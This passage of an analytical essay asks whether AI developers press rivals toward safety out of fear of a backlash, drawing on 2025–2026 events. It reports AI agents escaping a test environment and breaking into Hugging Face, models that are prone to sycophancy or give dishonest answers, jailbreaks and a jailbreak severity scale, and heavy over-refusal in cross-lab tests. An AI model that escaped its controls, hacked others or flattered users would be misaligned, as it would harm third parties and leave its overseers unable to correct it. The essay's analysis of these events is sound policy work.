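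xAI published a risk management framework and its first model card in August. The criticism may have hastened them, but xAI had already promised such a framework in Seoul, and new European duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect that month. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce risk very little. xAI would accept a model that was dishonest in just under half of the cases in one standard test, for example, and the critic thought that test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

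The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to early November 2025, found that companies outside the leading group were still far behind on basic transparency. The scandal over Grok's sexual images followed two months later, and xAI received a failing grade in July 2026. The researchers' criticism may have sped up the release of some documents, but there is little sign that it made xAI more careful.

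### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

A developer that wanted to go beyond public criticism could work through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can build or deploy frontier models, to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, and to have a review process that can delay or suspend a model. They must also support outside safety research and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years.

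These conditions could make an applicant improve its procedures, but they don't provide for inspecting companies after they join, or for fining or expelling members that stop meeting them.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Sharing was voluntary and limited to members, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A later update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures.

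In the earlier example of two developers, a penalty above 4 was enough to make both take care. Exclusion from the Forum's warnings might be a large enough penalty, but it would also deprive a careless developer of information that could prevent an accident for which every developer might suffer. The Forum instead plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent accidents, but it makes membership less valuable and exclusion less of a threat.

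Warning a competitor helps it by sparing it the work of finding the problem itself. But a developer that gives warnings can expect some in return, so the exchange might be worthwhile even if no government would ever respond to an accident. The Forum gives national security and public safety as its reasons and does not mention a backlash. It also keeps the exchanges confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company that received a warning acted on it.

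### Tests on each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models so they would not interfere with the other's tests. They published the results in August.

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models followed their instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In a test of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic was concerned that people could misuse OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found that every model except o3 was somewhat prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

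Both companies took a risk by giving a competitor material that it could use against them. OpenAI described the exercise almost as peer pressure, writing that AI developers must "continue to hold each other accountable" for the sake of the field and the world. Anthropic said it wanted to improve testing methods and establish good practice, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Neither company gave fear of regulation as its reason. Rivalry is an unlikely motive, since each published results in which the other's models did better than its own.

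The tests probably did little to change either company's conduct. OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-5, had improved on some of the weaknesses Anthropic found, but it had released GPT-5 before the results came out and said it was already working on most of these problems. INPO's inspectors also watched how a utility's staff worked, but the tests covered only finished models, so they could not have revealed the weakness in the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped a year later.

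### Amazon's report to the government

The clearest case of one company making another change its safeguards came from Amazon in June 2026. Amazon builds its own AI models but also sells access to Anthropic's. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire.

When Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every developer's most advanced models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according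 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government imposed its export controls that night.

Before it put Fable back on the market, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first insisted the problem was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix it. If the first account is right, a private warning achieved little until the government acted, much as happened with INPO's warnings to the managers of Peach Bottom.

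The gain in safety was probably small. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had only asked the kind of questions that people defending a computer system would ask.

Amazon put its own investment at considerable risk, but Jassy may not have expected the government to respond so severely. If he did not, we can infer little about his motives from the risk Amazon took. Amazon said only that governments often ask it for security advice. It had good reason to worry about attacks on its cloud customers, to stay on good terms with officials, and perhaps to weaken a competitor, although it owned a large stake in that competitor.

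Fear of a backlash is a poor explanation, because someone who wanted to keep the government from restricting the industry would be unlikely to tell the Treasury secretary that every developer's best models were a concern. The other companies may also have learned that a report to the government can bring on the restrictions they fear. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and a few regretted that they never got to use Fable.

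### A shared scale for jailbreaks

After the export controls, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company wanted one because developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were most urgent, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

The draft that Anthropic published runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores four things and adds the scores together:

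- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little work it takes to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The assessor can raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, but it would now be at level 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

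By Anthropic's account, every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack that Fable had written for Amazon's researchers. The scale would therefore probably have put Amazon's discovery at level 0, which would have supported Anthropic in its dispute with the government. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is hardly an emergency, but the scale compares each model with what the others already allow. If every developer's safeguards let through the same dangerous request, a jailbreak that achieved only that would be rated level 0. The scale can help a government decide whether to withdraw one model, but it gives developers no reason to raise a low standard that they all share.

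Fear of restrictions is a more plausible motive for the scale than for the earlier acts. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, and an agreed standard might prevent a repeat. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the work although the order did not cover their models. Even so, the companies were responding to a restriction that had already been imposed, as the utilities did in 1979, and they wanted to change the government's behaviour as well as one another's. Anthropic wanted any rules based on the scale to become law and apply equally to every frontier developer.

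### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave OpenAI's rivals their best reason yet to demand more care from the company. OpenAI itself paused some of its training, and Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But within days he was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the attack, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported.

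No rival is known to have demanded to inspect OpenAI's test environment or refused to do business with the company until it improved. Anthropic was badly placed to make such a demand because it had also disclosed a break-in by its own models, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounted. A developer with the same fault as its rival may not want anyone to scrutinize either of them. Still, both companies made their failures public, whereas the owners of other Babcock & Wilcox reactors had wanted to end a trial that was exposing theirs.

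Kahn and Forlini found that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, the victim, responded to the attack by calling for more regulation. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, instead argued for open models without restrictions, which his company had needed to investigate the attack. Hugging Face hosts such models, so his position also suited its business.

In late August OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint letter on cyber threats. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous security weaknesses and governments to share intelligence and pay for cyber defence. They also asked frontier developers to give their most capable models to defenders during a major attack. These measures could limit the damage from an accident and so soften the public's reaction, but they would not help a developer contain its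 own agents.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who were also criticising their own employer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Dean Ball, another OpenAI executive, said that the company needed a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents but, like others in the industry, did not yet have one. OpenAI was working on one. A public report would give rivals something to act on, but a company could just as well publish it to satisfy customers, regulators or future shareholders.

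### Asking for a referee

Developers have been more willing to ask for an outside body that would restrain all of them. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA is funded by the brokerage industry and supervises brokers under a government agency's oversight.

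Under the proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would test models for dangerous abilities, such as those in cybersecurity, and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Developers might later need its review to sell a model in the United States. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, so a body with similar powers would have far more power over developers than the Frontier Model Forum has.

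Hassabis had discussed his proposal for an AI standards body with competing developers and with American and European officials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). He told Axios that the heads of the other leading developers agreed at a high level, and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described growing support for the proposal.

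Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all praised the proposal, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". Ma's *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026) reported that Amodei said in August that he supported a body like FINRA. Such agreement is unusual among companies that compete this hard, but their praise did not commit them to anything. The chief executives also disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei would give it to the government, whereas Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models to make them comply.

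Hassabis's stated reason was that an intense commercial and geopolitical race was making the technology more dangerous, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The timing suggests another possible motive. In the previous five weeks, the government had taken two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back three of its models. Companies would probably find a body with published tests easier to deal with than sudden calls from officials. If that was part of its appeal, the supporters feared restrictions, though not ones caused by public anger. They would all also gain from a system that slowed their rivals, and a large company could afford the reviews more easily than a small one.

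Later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, which is the problem in the earlier example of two developers.

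A petition by employees may have put little pressure on their employers. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so signing it was unlikely to anger OpenAI, at least. Explaining why he signed, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that developers had to coordinate "to survive". Alex Zhao, another signatory from OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and feared that governments would tolerate catastrophic risks so as not to fall behind. Both were afraid of the technology itself. Someone who mainly feared heavy regulation would be unlikely to ask for a system that could slow the whole industry.

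### Rehearsing the "day after"

The best evidence that executives privately expect a backlash is Curi (2026), *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published on 9 October 2026. It reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through what would happen if the public and politicians revolted after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

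According to Curi, the first serious harm from unsafe AI would turn an already wary public further against the technology, Altman and Amodei, and President Trump for his reluctance to regulate it. The planners assumed the Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and then move quickly to shut down AI. But they also thought the Democrats would run into difficulties, because Congress might not understand the technology, a slowdown could damage a fragile economy, and anyone could already download models capable of causing harm. A Democratic aide replied, in effect, that Washington can act in a real crisis, citing the parties' cooperation during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic.

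The planning included exercises in which staff imagined the worst cases, but focused on educating members of Congress. The executives knew regulation had no chance of passing at the time. They wanted to influence the laws and policies that politicians would turn to after a disaster. OpenAI confirmed that its teams "work through a range of potential scenarios" but said it did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

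These executives were spending time on private exercises, which is much better evidence of what they believe than a speech, although companies also plan for many things they do not expect to happen. The executives seem to accept most of the steps by which a disaster would lead to restrictions, and to think that the restrictions might cover the whole industry.

But nothing in Curi's account involves making a rival more careful. An executive who expects a disaster whatever anyone does has more reason to prepare for the reaction than to prevent the accident. Suppose a developer would lose 300 in a backlash, as in the earlier example, and thinks the chance of one is 80 per cent. A campaign in Congress that reduced the loss to 240 would be worth 48 (80 per cent of 60). Persuading a rival to take a precaution that lowered the chance by two percentage points would be worth only 6. The campaign would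 also weaken developers' reason to police one another, because two developers who would lose only 240 each are slightly better off if both skip the precaution.

The planners also expected a dispute about blame. Curi described a hacker who allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell the data. If an attack like that brought down a bank, each of the developers involved could blame the others. A company can protect itself in advance by keeping good records of its own conduct, but this doesn't make anyone else safer.

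### Lobbying and election money

Developers have also tried to influence laws before any disaster has happened. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored a law on frontier models, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios.

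An audit law would apply to OpenAI's competitors as well as to OpenAI. A developer that was very afraid of a rival's accident might accept the inconvenience of being audited to know that someone was checking the rival. OpenAI may have had other objections, such as to following different rules in each state. In September it signed the White House commitment to voluntary audits, but these bind only the companies that agree to them, which are unlikely to include the most careless.

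The industry has also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes strict state regulation of AI. It launched with more than $100 million in pledges. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The group chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

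Leading the Future's backers were paying to prevent rules that would have made some of their competitors more careful. They may sincerely fear heavy regulation but believe that politicians who already want it are a greater danger than an accident at a rival. Andreessen draws this lesson from nuclear history, and it leads to political spending instead of peer pressure.

Anthropic's gift comes closer to meeting the test, because it was expensive and supported laws that would bind other developers. Anthropic had also argued in 2024 that early rules could prevent badly designed ones later, so fear of a backlash may have been one of its reasons. Its other reasons included its long-standing worry about catastrophic harm and a possible advantage over competitors that were less prepared for such laws. The gift could change a rival's conduct only if the candidates it supported won and then passed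 a law, which is a slow and uncertain way to stop one company from taking a particular risk.

### Pressure that leaves no public record

Developers may press one another in private. A chief executive can call a rival, or a researcher can warn a former colleague. If the rival fixes the problem, neither company has much reason to tell anyone. The public would have been less likely to learn of Amazon's warning to Anthropic if the matter had ended with the warning. Public cases therefore probably underrepresent disputes that were settled quietly, and the small number of known examples is weak evidence that developers don't press one another.

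Planned share offerings give OpenAI and Anthropic another reason to be discreet. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in September that both were trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. A public dispute about safety could scare investors away from both, so even a developer that was very worried about its rival might prefer to complain privately.

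Some records could show whether such pressure exists. The Frontier Model Forum could publish how many warnings its members sent and how many led to a fix, without revealing the details. Developers' contracts might let the cloud companies that sell their models withdraw one over a safety problem. Freedom of information requests might produce messages to officials, and a lawsuit could force companies to hand over emails and board minutes. The public can read INPO's letter about Peach Bottom only because the utility passed it to the NRC.

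The share offerings may produce evidence, because a company must tell investors about serious risks to its business. A prospectus that listed an accident at a rival as one of those risks would suggest that the company had thought about its shared stake. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so the warning alone would prove little. Board minutes would be much stronger evidence if they showed directors approving money to inspect or help a rival and giving the threat of new restrictions as the reason.
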